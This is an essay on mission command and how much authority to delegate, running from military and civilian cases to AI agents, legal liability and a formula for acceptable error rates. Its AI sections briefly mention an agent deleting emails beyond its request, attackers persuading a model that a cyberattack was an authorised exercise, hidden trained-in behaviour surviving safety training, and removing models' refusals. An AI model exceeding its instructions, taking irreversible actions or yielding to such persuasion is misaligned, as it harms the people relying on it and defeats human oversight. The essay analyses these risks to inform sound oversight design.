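Still, Steinmetz's success in 1866 was a poor guide to how he would use his new authority, because it had shown skill and nerve but had hardly tested whether he would give up a chance of glory for somebody else's plan. As a corps commander he could do very well by winning the fight in front of him, but as an army commander in 1870 he also had to stay out of his neighbour's way and sometimes leave a fight to someone else. Moltke's staff had explained the plan to him several times, so ignorance does not explain what he did. He seems to have taken the order to clear the roads as an attempt to keep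 him out of the fighting.

### Baghdad, 2003

The American drive into Baghdad is a favourite modern example of initiative. *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016), a collection of essays and cases from the U.S. Army, includes a detailed account. On 5 April 2003 a battalion with 731 soldiers and 30 tanks drove through western Baghdad to the airport in two hours and twenty minutes. One American died. Colonel David Perkins, the brigade commander, rode with the column and concluded that the defenders were poorly coordinated.

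Perkins's superiors wanted another raid two days later. He proposed to seize the government district in the centre and stay there, hoping to bring down Saddam Hussein's regime. Lieutenant General William Wallace, the corps commander, rejected the idea because the brigade might be cut off in a hostile city without fuel or ammunition. He told the brigade to go as far as a highway interchange and come back.

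Perkins planned for both possibilities. He set himself four conditions for staying:

- his brigade could reach the centre without getting stuck
- it could hold defensible and symbolic ground there
- it could keep the supply road open
- it had enough supplies for the night

During the attack on 7 April he radioed the division's assistant commander, said resistance was lighter than before and argued he could meet all four. The assistant commander agreed to pass this on and told him to keep advancing. Shortly after 7 a.m. the column turned towards the palaces before anyone had approved it. Wallace noticed the turn on his tracking screen and asked the division commander to explain it. After a long silence, Wallace agreed.

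The operation then came close to failing. A rocket hit the brigade's headquarters, killed three soldiers and cut communications for a while. Iraqi fighters ambushed a supply convoy, destroying five trucks and killing two soldiers. Perkins had given himself until 10 a.m. to ask for permission to spend the night, but by then the supply road was still contested. He later said a formal decision matrix would probably have weighed against staying. He waited anyway and had his tanks turn off their engines to save fuel. The division sent another battalion to secure part of the road, and supplies got through a few hours before sunset. Television soon showed American tanks at Hussein's palaces, and his government collapsed shortly afterwards.

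Perkins was well placed to judge the risk because he had driven up the same highway two days earlier against many of the same defenders. He also kept his superiors informed, so they could have stopped him, whereas Steinmetz had tried to avoid supervision.

Even so, this is an awkward example of disciplined initiative. Wallace had already considered and rejected this plan, and Perkins could reach his division by radio, so under the Army's rule for departing from orders he should normally have waited for a decision. Lighter resistance did change the situation, but only modestly. If the supply convoys had failed to get through, military colleges might now teach the same turn as an example of a commander exceeding his authority.

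### Tanks that waited for permission

On D-Day, 6 June 1944, two of the strongest German armoured divisions within reach of the Normandy beaches belonged to a reserve that only Hitler's headquarters could release. Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, ordered them towards the coast before dawn and asked for confirmation. Headquarters halted them and did not release them until the afternoon. Low cloud had hidden the roads from Allied aircraft in the morning, but by the time the divisions could move, the aircraft made daylight travel dangerous. One division first fought on 7 June and the other later.

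Both divisions were well equipped, and Rundstedt was closer to events than Hitler, who was in the Bavarian Alps. But Rundstedt knew little more than Hitler about the most important question, whether Normandy was the main invasion or a diversion from a landing near Calais. Central control of the reserve therefore had a sensible purpose, since tanks sent to the wrong beach would have been hard to get back. The approval procedure was the weaker part because it was far too slow for a decision that was most valuable in the first few hours.

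It is uncertain how much the delay hurt the German defence. A third armoured division, the 21st Panzer, was outside this reserve and already near the beaches. It spent much of the day moving under changing orders and attacked only late in the afternoon. A few of its troops reached the sea, but they withdrew that night. Earlier permission would have given the other two divisions a better chance, but they would still have faced confused orders, naval gunfire and Allied aircraft.

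### How far armies practise what they teach

An army's victories are weak evidence of whether Mission Command works if the army rarely practised it. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* discusses research by the historian Marco Sigg, who compared German theory with practice from 1869 to 1945. Sigg found that junior commanders in three Second World War divisions seldom acted independently. Radio and the German habit of leading from the front let their superiors direct them closely. A training official wrote in 1944 that officers should expect 5% deviation from orders and 95% adherence, which looks like a rule of thumb rather than a count. The three divisions were mostly defending, which may have left less room for initiative.

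Senior German commanders, by contrast, often went beyond their orders and sometimes acted against the intent behind them. Sigg attributes this to ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher headquarters and a constant tendency to overrate what an attack could achieve. Stahel found similar behaviour among the generals who led Germany's armoured forces, and concludes that there was never a golden age when everyone acted on a shared understanding. Independence in the German army seems to have depended more on rank and temperament than on anyone's assessment of competence.

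The U.S. Army has been fairly open about its difficulties with Mission Command. Voss (2019), in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, quotes General Stephen Townsend, then head of Army training and doctrine, as saying that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, said the Army preached Mission Command but did not necessarily practise it day to day. He thought soldiers had to use it even for administrative tasks if they were going to rely on it in war.

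Practice falls furthest short in routine work at home bases. War Room analysed 52 research projects on Mission Command by students at the Army War College and found that excessive bureaucracy at home bases was a recurring obstacle. For example, soldiers had to fill in a risk-planning worksheet before travelling on leave. When something goes wrong, the usual response is a new checklist or a higher level of approval, and these tend to stay in place after the problem has gone. Leaders who fear that a subordinate's mistake will damage their own careers have a further reason to keep control.

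Some of this control may be justified. In focus groups, senior officers and sergeants said that mid-ranking leaders lacked the experience to run training at home. Those leaders may have excelled in combat but had little practice organising a rifle range. They will not get that practice if their superiors organise the training for them, so a reasonable restriction can continue indefinitely.

The Israeli army once had a strong reputation for initiative. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) examines how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command. The Israelis gave field commanders great freedom in their early wars, partly out of necessity and partly because of their informal culture. Years of policing occupied territory later encouraged closer supervision, because one patrol's mistake could have political consequences. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, many officers received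 confusing orders, and some senior commanders directed the fighting from screens far behind the front. An army can therefore lose the habit of delegation even if its officers still believe in it. Shamir's explanation is plausible, but Israel's opponents, equipment and political aims also changed over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the army's poor performance in 2006 came from its style of command.

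Armed forces also change how much they delegate for reasons that have little to do with their subordinates' competence. According to *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024), better communications had encouraged the U.S. Air Force and Navy to centralise. A bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East may need a tanker from one command and directions from a control aircraft from another, so somebody has to coordinate them. Both services adopted Mission Command after 2010 largely because they expected China or Russia to attack their communications in a war. A unit that loses contact with headquarters has to make its own decisions, whether or not it has shown that it can.

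Kikuchi also cites the military historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that command involves a trade-off over who bears uncertainty. Senior commanders who take decisions away from subordinates reduce their own uncertainty but leave their subordinates less sure of what will happen next. Delegating those decisions gives subordinates more certainty, but senior commanders then have to tolerate knowing less.

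### The case for moving decisions to whoever understands most

Some critics think the Army should not start from a preference for delegation. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that an organisation should give each decision to the person who best understands the situation and can still decide in time. This person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Hill and Niemi call this approach "flexive command" and treat Mission Command as one of its forms.

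Military history does not consistently favour decentralised armies. The Macedonian phalanx and the small Roman units called maniples depended on soldiers keeping formation, so independent decisions inside them would have been disastrous. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus gained an advantage from uniform drill and massed musket fire, which brought units under closer control. Dispersed forces have often benefited from more recent technology, but this need not always be the case.

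Hill and Niemi also think the Army overrates speed. George Custer acted quickly and on his own judgment at the Little Bighorn in 1876, and he and all the men with him died. Quintus Fabius Maximus protected Rome from Hannibal by dragging out the war and avoiding a decisive battle. A fast decision is useful only if it is good enough, and a commander can sometimes slow the enemy down rather than decide faster.

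They would decide where authority should sit by looking at how fast decisions have to be made, how complex the problems are, how well people can communicate and what failure would mean politically. Strategic risk and difficult technical problems tend to move decisions up the hierarchy, while poor communications, local detail and many simultaneous operations tend to move them down. Their example of a hard technical problem is the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, when the astronauts needed engineers on the ground to work out how to keep their air breathable.

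Advocates of delegation sometimes reply that micromanagement damages morale because officers hate it. Hill and Niemi answer that "defeat and death are even worse for morale". They also doubt that sharing the commander's intent will make ordinary officers decide as a brilliant one would, because exceptional judgment is rare and officers don't gain it by being told the purpose of an operation.

The critique is strongest against a general presumption in favour of delegation. The Army's 2019 definition partly addresses it by limiting decentralised execution to where it suits the situation. One problem with flexive command is that someone has to identify the person with the best understanding before the result is known. At Königgrätz, the Austrian IV Corps commander knew more than Benedek about the fighting in the wood, but less about what the whole battle required. Flexive command also relies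 on good communications, which the Air Force and Navy expect to lose.

### Procurement officers in Pakistan

Military cases seldom show what would have happened if authority had been delegated differently, but an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, does. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) studied 600 procurement officers who buy everyday supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Normally, a separate government accounting office has to approve their spending. This office is supposed to prevent waste and corruption, but it can also delay a purchase or keep asking for more documents.

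The economists randomly assigned officers to four groups. One worked under the usual rules, one received more autonomy, one could earn bonuses for getting good value, and one had both autonomy and bonuses. Officers with more autonomy had cash they could spend without prior approval, and the monitors could demand only documents on a fixed list. The economists then compared what the groups paid for similar ordinary goods, such as paper, adjusting for differences in quality.

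Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they worked better where the monitor did not cause such delays. Suppliers who expect to wait months for their money will probably charge more however hard the officer bargains, so a bonus for the officer can do little when the monitor causes the delay.

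The experiment is much stronger evidence than a battle story because chance, not ability or a helpful superior, determined which officers got more autonomy. It therefore shows that the existing officers could handle more authority than the system gave them. It also shows that the value of autonomy depends on who would otherwise have the final say, since removing a slow monitor saves more than removing a prompt one.

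The experiment involved paper and similar supplies, which are fairly standard goods, so it was possible to check afterwards whether an officer had paid too much. Overpaying for a box of paper also does little harm. The result is much weaker evidence about a contract to build a hospital, where quality is harder to judge and one corrupt decision could cost more than years of savings on stationery.

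### Aid workers and their headquarters

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines when aid agencies should let their field staff decide how to run a project. Field staff usually know more about local officials and changing conditions than headquarters does. But headquarters has to account for the money, which encourages it to set targets and approve changes itself.

Honig assembled data on more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies. He compared how agencies that gave their field staff different amounts of autonomy performed in more and less predictable environments. He also carried out eight case studies, in matched pairs, of projects in Liberia and South Africa. In these he compared America's USAID, which was more tightly controlled from above, with Britain's Department for International Development, which gave its field staff more discretion.

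Projects generally did worse as conditions became less predictable, but performance fell less in agencies with more autonomy. Autonomy was more valuable where headquarters could not easily tell whether the work had succeeded. An adviser can help a ministry manage its staff better without producing anything easy to count. If headquarters demands numbers anyway, the adviser may hold many training sessions that change nothing. Honig found a better case for control from above when the setting was stable and the task was easier to measure, such as building a road, because targets can direct that kind of work without distorting it much.

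The study covers far more cases than any military history, but Honig did not assign autonomy at random, so agencies with more of it may also have had better staff or more patient governments. Project ratings also rely on evaluators' judgments, and agencies apply different standards. Comparing how each agency's results change as conditions become less predictable reduces this problem but does not remove it. The case studies help explain why control from headquarters sometimes fails, but eight projects cannot show how often it does.

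In both studies, autonomy helped when approval from above added more delay or distortion than useful knowledge. In Punjab, the economists could compare prices afterwards and confirm that officers had used their freedom well, but in Honig's study, field judgment helped most in work that headquarters found hard to measure. An organisation may therefore have the most reason to delegate authority where it is hardest to tell whether its staff deserve that authority.

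### Judging competence by results

A good result is weak evidence of a good decision. Suppose that half of all bold decisions are sound, that sound ones succeed 70% of the time and that unsound ones succeed 40% of the time. A single success then raises the probability that the decision was sound from 50% to only about 64%. If historians wrote only about the successes, roughly a third of the decisions they described would be unsound.

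Historians and armies tend to write about successes. Finney and Klug present their cases partly to demonstrate the benefits of Mission Command, so a success like Baghdad was a natural choice. By 2012, Perkins was a lieutenant general at the Combined Arms Center, the Army organisation that later produced their book. The account can still be true, and it describes the near-failures candidly. But a colonel whose unauthorised turn had ended in disaster would have been less likely to reach a position where he could shape the Army's ideas about initiative.

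Results also affect which behaviour an army rewards. In August 1914 the German corps commander Hermann von François attacked the Russians despite orders to defend further back. He did not tell his superiors, who learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won and suffered no consequences. Other officers could reasonably have concluded that concealment was acceptable as long as the attack worked, which is a dangerous lesson for an army that depends on subordinates reporting their decisions.

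The Prussian General Staff tried to avoid judging officers by results. In 1864 Friedrich Karl, then a corps commander, attacked the Danish town of Missunde a day early and failed, with nearly 200 casualties. In its published account, the staff praised his decision as a correct reading of the situation, even though Moltke had written beforehand that a crossing there would be very difficult. This approach protects people who make reasonable choices and have bad luck, but it can also protect people who make bad choices. In the same series of case studies, the staff avoided criticising Steinmetz for Spicheren because it did not want to discourage initiative. By 1906 the staff's historians were putting more emphasis on the limits of independent action.

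A fairer assessment would look at what a subordinate knew at the time, which alternatives were available and whether the choice served the commander's purpose. It would compare many decisions, including cautious ones and failures. This is rarely possible for battles, because records are incomplete and no two situations are alike. Comparing Alvensleben with Bonin is about as close as the historical cases come to a controlled comparison, but the two men started from different places and had very different experiences in the previous week.

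Training exercises could provide better evidence, because an army can put several units through the same scenario and vary how much freedom their commanders have. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from five large U.S. Army exercises in the 2025 financial year, which trained commanders and their staffs for large-scale war. The observations are meant to improve how units fight. To measure the effect of delegation, the Army would have to assign tighter and looser control at random, as the economists in Punjab did, and record cautious decisions as carefully as bold ones.

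## What carries over from a human subordinate to an AI agent

Several military writers now want commanders to treat AI systems as subordinates rather than tools. The comparison works best for giving instructions, since a person can explain a purpose and its limits to an agent in much the same words as to an officer. It works worst for trust and blame, because an agent has no career to lose and nobody can punish it. Some differences help the person in charge. For example, anyone can put an agent through the same exercise a thousand times, which no army can do with an officer.

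### Four proposals for commanding machines

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) takes the comparison between human subordinates and AI agents most literally. Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, runs dozens of agents as a hobby. They buy underpriced computer hardware before resellers can, and he expects them to carry on when they can't reach him. He thinks the military should put agents under named commanders, qualify them on real missions, run them on models that units control themselves, and have people take responsibility for the risk.

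Nichols would look at results on individual tasks to decide what an agent qualifies for. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours. It also failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen an officer plan a long operation can assume the officer can read a map, but this kind of inference is unsafe with an agent.

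Nichols proposes a one-year trial in which about six officers each lead a unit of ten people and many agents. The ten would include a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. He concedes that his own experience is only an anecdote, because it comes from a basement rather than a battlefield and nobody audits his results.

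*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". In the paper, control means that a person supervises a system directly and can intervene. An enemy can jam the connection this requires, and constant supervision makes the machine much slower. Under command, a person sets the intent and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them.

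They illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles keep aircraft from landing. The commander assigns the evacuation to a driverless vehicle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly hidden one. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed, and it must notify the commander and recommend what to do if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission back and leaves. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the report arrives.

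The vehicle behaved correctly under the U.S. Army's rule for subordinates who are out of contact, but its order was incomplete because the commander had not said what to do if nobody answered. The story can't show that a real vehicle would choose well, since the detour's success was invented.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, earlier used the same phrase for a different idea. Some autonomous systems act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that the people watching them stop paying attention. She suggests that commanders make the hard decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. The commander would work through scenarios in simulation, at a pace people can follow, with help from lawyers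 and engineers. The directive would then specify the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep.

This is closer to a very detailed order than to a statement of intent. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people, who can interpret what they are told. She acknowledges that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that are hard to plan for. She replies that people can restrict a machine to certain functions, and that it can't change its mind or deviate from what they authorised. That may be true of a torpedo with few functions, but it is not true of agents built on language models. Emily's agent, for example, deleted emails after she had asked only for suggestions.

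Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that instructions are enough. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, state-linked attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an operation against about thirty organisations. Oktenli would therefore enforce the commander's authority while the system runs, using a mechanism outside the model that does not respond to persuasion. This mechanism would hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and cancel it if no authorisation arrived. The system could collect more sensor data without approval, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

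The Army tells a human subordinate who is in doubt and out of contact to act, whereas Oktenli's system would stop. Stopping is probably the better default for a strike, because an army can often attack the target later but cannot undo a wrong attack. But if a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier stops at a fallen tree to wait for a signal, the soldier may die. Neither default suits every action, so commanders have to decide in advance, for each kind of action, what the agent should do when nobody answers.

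### Testing the comparison

Robert Bunker, an expert on international security, assessed in 2020 how well the principles of Mission Command fit armed robots. According to the Association of the United States Army, he observed that the doctrine was only about humans, and that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues revised his assessments in light of their story and recent progress in AI.

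| Principle | Does it apply to machines? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The new verdicts on intent and mission orders are reasonable, because current language models can work from a purpose, an end state and a list of limits written in ordinary language. Asking a model for a backbrief before every task also takes almost no time or effort. But a good backbrief is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from an officer, because models are very good at paraphrasing.

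Shared understanding is harder to carry over. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that Mission Command rests on education and shared experience, which give soldiers common reference points. They think a soldier could state an intent to a swarm of drones if its software had the same reference points, and they want the Army to collect these as data. A language model may draw on more military history than the officer using it knows, but it has not trained with that officer, and it has no information about a unit's or company's unwritten habits unless somebody has written them down for it. Hepworth and colleagues' "yes" is premature, because they themselves say that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

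Nobody claims that mutual trust carries over. The agent's trust in its commander may be unnecessary, since an agent does not need to believe that its commander will support it after an honest mistake. The commander's confidence in the agent still matters, but it can rest only on test results, not on a shared past. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a warning by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that people tend to overtrust systems that have proved reliable, which could leave the AI commanding the humans in practice.

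Professional norms, the opinion of colleagues, hopes of promotion and fear of a court martial also give an officer reasons to respect limits. An agent lacks these reasons. Training can give a model habits that resemble norms, such as refusing harmful requests, but whoever controls the model can remove them. Nichols strips refusals out of some of his models because he thinks vendors add them to limit their liability or to satisfy a foreign government. The procedure is imprecise, so he retests the models afterwards. For military use, he suggests that engineers could also train the models on the law of war and that armed services officials should check the result. Even so, an agent without refusals doesn't protect others from a bad commander the way an officer who would refuse an unlawful order does.

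An AI agent's lack of a career has some advantages. Steinmetz wanted glory, and François hid an attack from his superiors. An agent has no promotion to seek, although its training may have given it other bad habits.

People may also misread an agent's initiative. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant. That mistake is harmless, but a commander who takes a similar quirk for good judgment may give the agent more freedom than it has earned.

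Hepworth and colleagues seem wrong about risk acceptance. They reason that machines are good at estimating risks and choosing between them, but in the doctrine, accepting risk is mainly the commander's job. In their story, the vehicle calculates the danger of each route, and the commander accepts the risk.

### Copies, tests and replacements

An officer might take part in a few dozen large exercises in a career, and goes into each one remembering the earlier ones. A principal can give an agent the same scenario thousands of times, resetting its memory after each run and changing one detail at a time. In the example of the collapsed bridge, a tester could move the second bridge, break the radio or put civilians on the road, and count how often the agent leaves its assigned area. The tester could also run every version under both tight and loose instructions, the comparison armies have not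 made with human commanders. Running many tests helps only if they resemble the real work.

Results from one copy of an agent are also good evidence about the others if they use the same model, harness and permissions, whereas testing one lieutenant reveals little about the next. But copies also share faults, and Nichols points out that an agent's bad day can therefore affect a thousand others in a way that a soldier's does not.

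Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task a day, with a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, they will make about ten mistakes a day, and the manager will soon know the error rate. If all the errors come from one shared fault that news or market events trigger on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 copies will fail on those days and none will fail on the others. The average error rate is the same, but there is about a 60% chance that the manager will see no mistakes in the first 50 days. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because copies receive different instructions and documents.

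Shared faults are also easier to repair. If engineers find and correct a fault in a model they control, they can update every copy, whereas an army has to retrain people one by one. The fault may be hard to find, though. Nichols cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained hidden behaviour into models, and the behaviour survived safety training.

Officers change slowly, and their colleagues usually notice, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight while its name, login and permissions stay the same. The principal then has to decide whether the old approval still holds. A vendor or government can also take the model away. Nichols points to the 2026 order for U.S. federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and prefers models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are held by the unit itself. This protects against unannounced changes, but the unit then has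 to do the testing and repairs that a vendor might otherwise do.

### Who answers for a military agent

When a commander delegates to an officer, both are responsible for what follows. Nichols argues that an AI agent can pass tasks to other agents, as an officer can to subordinates, but can't share the blame. Commanders can withdraw it from a mission, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander who fielded the agent bears its share of the blame, even when the agent has created further agents and given them tasks that no person wrote.

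American policy also places responsibility on the chain of command. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow people to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires AI systems in use to preserve clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that commanders at every level are personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this puts accountability inside the military rather than with external regulators. It is then clear who is accountable, but the institution that wanted the system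 also judges whether anyone misused it.

Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer limits. It argues that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off in time, and that states should ban those that target people. States have not agreed on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a UN weapons conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

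### When an agent exceeds its authority in law

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that, in civilian law, a human agent's actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. The agent becomes liable for any acts that go beyond this authority.

The principal may be liable as well. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, under which a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if the conduct was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. Ratifying means accepting an unauthorised act as one's own, much as the commander in the story approved the detour afterwards. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that principals are sometimes liable even when an agent departs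 from their instructions. Under "apparent authority", which *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) treats as a central concept, a principal whose own conduct makes an agent look authorised may have to honour what the agent agrees with an outsider.

Suppose a clerk is allowed to draft orders but not place them, and emails a supplier to buy $20,000 worth of office chairs. If the company had led the supplier to believe that the clerk could place orders, it would probably have to pay. It could then dismiss the clerk and perhaps recover some of the money from them. If an AI agent sends the same email from the company's purchasing address, the company may have to pay for the same reason. But the agent owns nothing and is not a legal person, so the company can't recover anything from it. At best, the company may have a claim against the agent's vendor.

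Courts therefore can't apply the human rules to AI unchanged. *Governing AI Agents* uses them only as a guide to a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise agents. If lawmakers copied just the rules on actual authority and ratification, the companies could escape liability whenever an agent exceeded its instructions. The victim would then bear the loss, because there would be no human agent to sue.

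*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument. The case concerned wrong information rather than an agent that exceeded its authority, so it only partly settles whether companies are responsible for what their software does.

Blycha and colleagues also argue that companies can no longer call such harm unforeseeable, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. A company could then be at fault for deploying an agent without adequate limits, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. They still see a "legal attribution gap", because current technical systems can show that an agent had access but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry of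 AI agents to close this gap, which gives them some reason to emphasise it, but the gap does follow from the difference between permission and authority.

### Whether "subordinate" hides the person responsible

Calling software a subordinate could make it easier to avoid blame. "My subordinate exceeded his orders" is sometimes a fair defence when the subordinate is human, because he made a choice and can answer for it. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. If managers get used to calling agents staff, this excuse may start to sound reasonable for software too.

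Nichols replies that his framing is meant to ensure "no human can hide behind what their agents did". Each agent would have a named commander, and each unit would keep its orders, model versions and records of human intervention. This improves on arrangements where the vendor, the certifying official and the operator can each blame the others. But the improvement comes from the named commander and the records, and an organisation could require both while calling the agent a tool. The word "subordinate" is more useful as a reminder to brief agents properly and check what they are qualified to do.

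A named person can also be the wrong one to blame. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible only if they were free to decide, knew enough about the situation and were able to act. If these conditions aren't met, the person blamed becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Oktenli describes a commander in this position as one who "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". An officer in charge of dozens of fast agents could easily end up in that position.

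*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the rule in agency law that a principal must be able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and revoke its authority throughout the relationship. If the named commander can't do these things while the AI agent is working, some of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided to deploy it that way.

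## A rule for deciding how much to delegate

For each kind of action, the principal can compare the expected result of letting the agent act without asking against the expected result of the best alternative, such as having a person do the work.

### The error rate a principal can accept

Let p be the probability that the agent gets an action wrong, G the gain from a correct action and L the loss from an error. Let H be the net value of the best alternative, after subtracting its own costs and mistakes. Delegating is better when

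(1 − p)G − pL > H

which rearranges to

p < (G − H)/(G + L)

The numerator is what the principal saves if the agent makes no mistakes, and the denominator is the difference in value between a correct action and a wrong one.

In the invoice example, suppose that paying an invoice correctly is worth $40 to the company and a clerk who processes it from scratch costs $30 in time and delay, so H is $10. If a wrong payment loses $5,000, p must be below 30/5,040, or about 0.6%. An agent that gets 99 payments in 100 right isn't good enough, because it would lose the company about $10 per invoice on average.

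A slow or expensive alternative lowers H and so raises the error rate worth accepting. This fits the result from Punjab, where autonomy helped most under monitors who delayed approvals. But L usually matters far more:

| Loss from an error | Highest acceptable error rate | One error in |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5.6% | 18 payments |
| $5,000 | 0.6% | 168 payments |
| $50,000 | 0.06% | 1,668 payments |
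| $500,000 | 0.006% | 16,668 payments |

Once L is much larger than G, a loss ten times as large requires an error rate about one-tenth as high. Few agents could meet the standard in the last row, and hardly any company has enough records to show that its agent does.

This is the reason for payment caps. Solving the same inequality for L gives the largest loss at which delegation is still worthwhile, ((1 − p)G − H)/p. This maximum loss is $2,960 for an agent with a 1% error rate and $14,960 for one with a 0.2% error rate. If an error can lose at most the whole payment, the company can cap each payment at the agent's maximum loss.

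The argument assumes that delegation saves about the same amount on every invoice. If prompt payment earned a 2% discount, the saving would grow with the invoice, and the acceptable error rate would stay near 2% however large the payment. A cap on single payments doesn't limit the total paid. A fraudster who fools the agent into paying $2,900 can try again the next day, so the company also needs a limit per supplier or per week.

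### When a review is worth its cost

The company can also let the agent prepare a payment and have somebody check it. Suppose a review costs c and catches a share r of the errors, and that catching an error prevents the whole loss. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L from the errors that get through. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes this comparison for invoices and other financial documents. Reviewing is cheaper when

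p × r × L > c

With an error rate of 0.2% and a possible loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $100 per payment. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $13.60 of this, less than the $20 cost of a review, while one who catches 89% saves $89. At these rates, a review is worth its cost for losses above about $73,500 with the weaker reviewer and about $11,200 with the stronger one. Both catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which compares people with an automated check on dangerous commands, so they only illustrate what might happen with invoices.

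Delegation may not be worthwhile even when the review is worth paying for. With the strong reviewer, the company gains $40 from a correct payment, spends $20 on the review and expects to lose $11 to missed errors. That leaves about $9, less than the $10 it would get if the clerk did the work.

If the reviewer catches every error, the condition becomes p > c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this version to individual answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to review if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. Applying the test to individual cases can make even a weak reviewer useful. Suppose the agent's average error rate is still 0.2%, but 5% of payments go to changed bank details and have an error rate of 3%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing one of these payments saves $204 on average, while reviewing any other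 payment saves less than $4. The company should review only the payments to changed bank details.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar suggests that organisations record how often a reviewer changes something that was already correct. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who needlessly holds up 1% of good payments will stop about five good payments for every wrong one submitted. The cost of those delays belongs in c.

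For organisations that can't put a price on an error, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes automating as much as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set tolerance. This rule is easier to explain to staff, but it counts a $200 mistake the same as a $50,000 one. A stricter automatic check doesn't always lower the error rate, because it may reject more good answers than bad ones.

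### An agent with a bias

So far we have assumed that every error is an accident. Economists have mostly studied a different problem, in which a well-informed agent's preferences consistently differ from the principal's.

Suppose an agent decides how much stock a shop orders, from nothing to $100,000. The right amount depends on demand, which the agent can observe and the principal can't. In the standard model, this range runs from 0 to 1, and the right amount is called the state. Every state is equally likely, and the loss is the square of the distance between the order and the right amount, so a $20,000 error is four times as bad as a $10,000 error.

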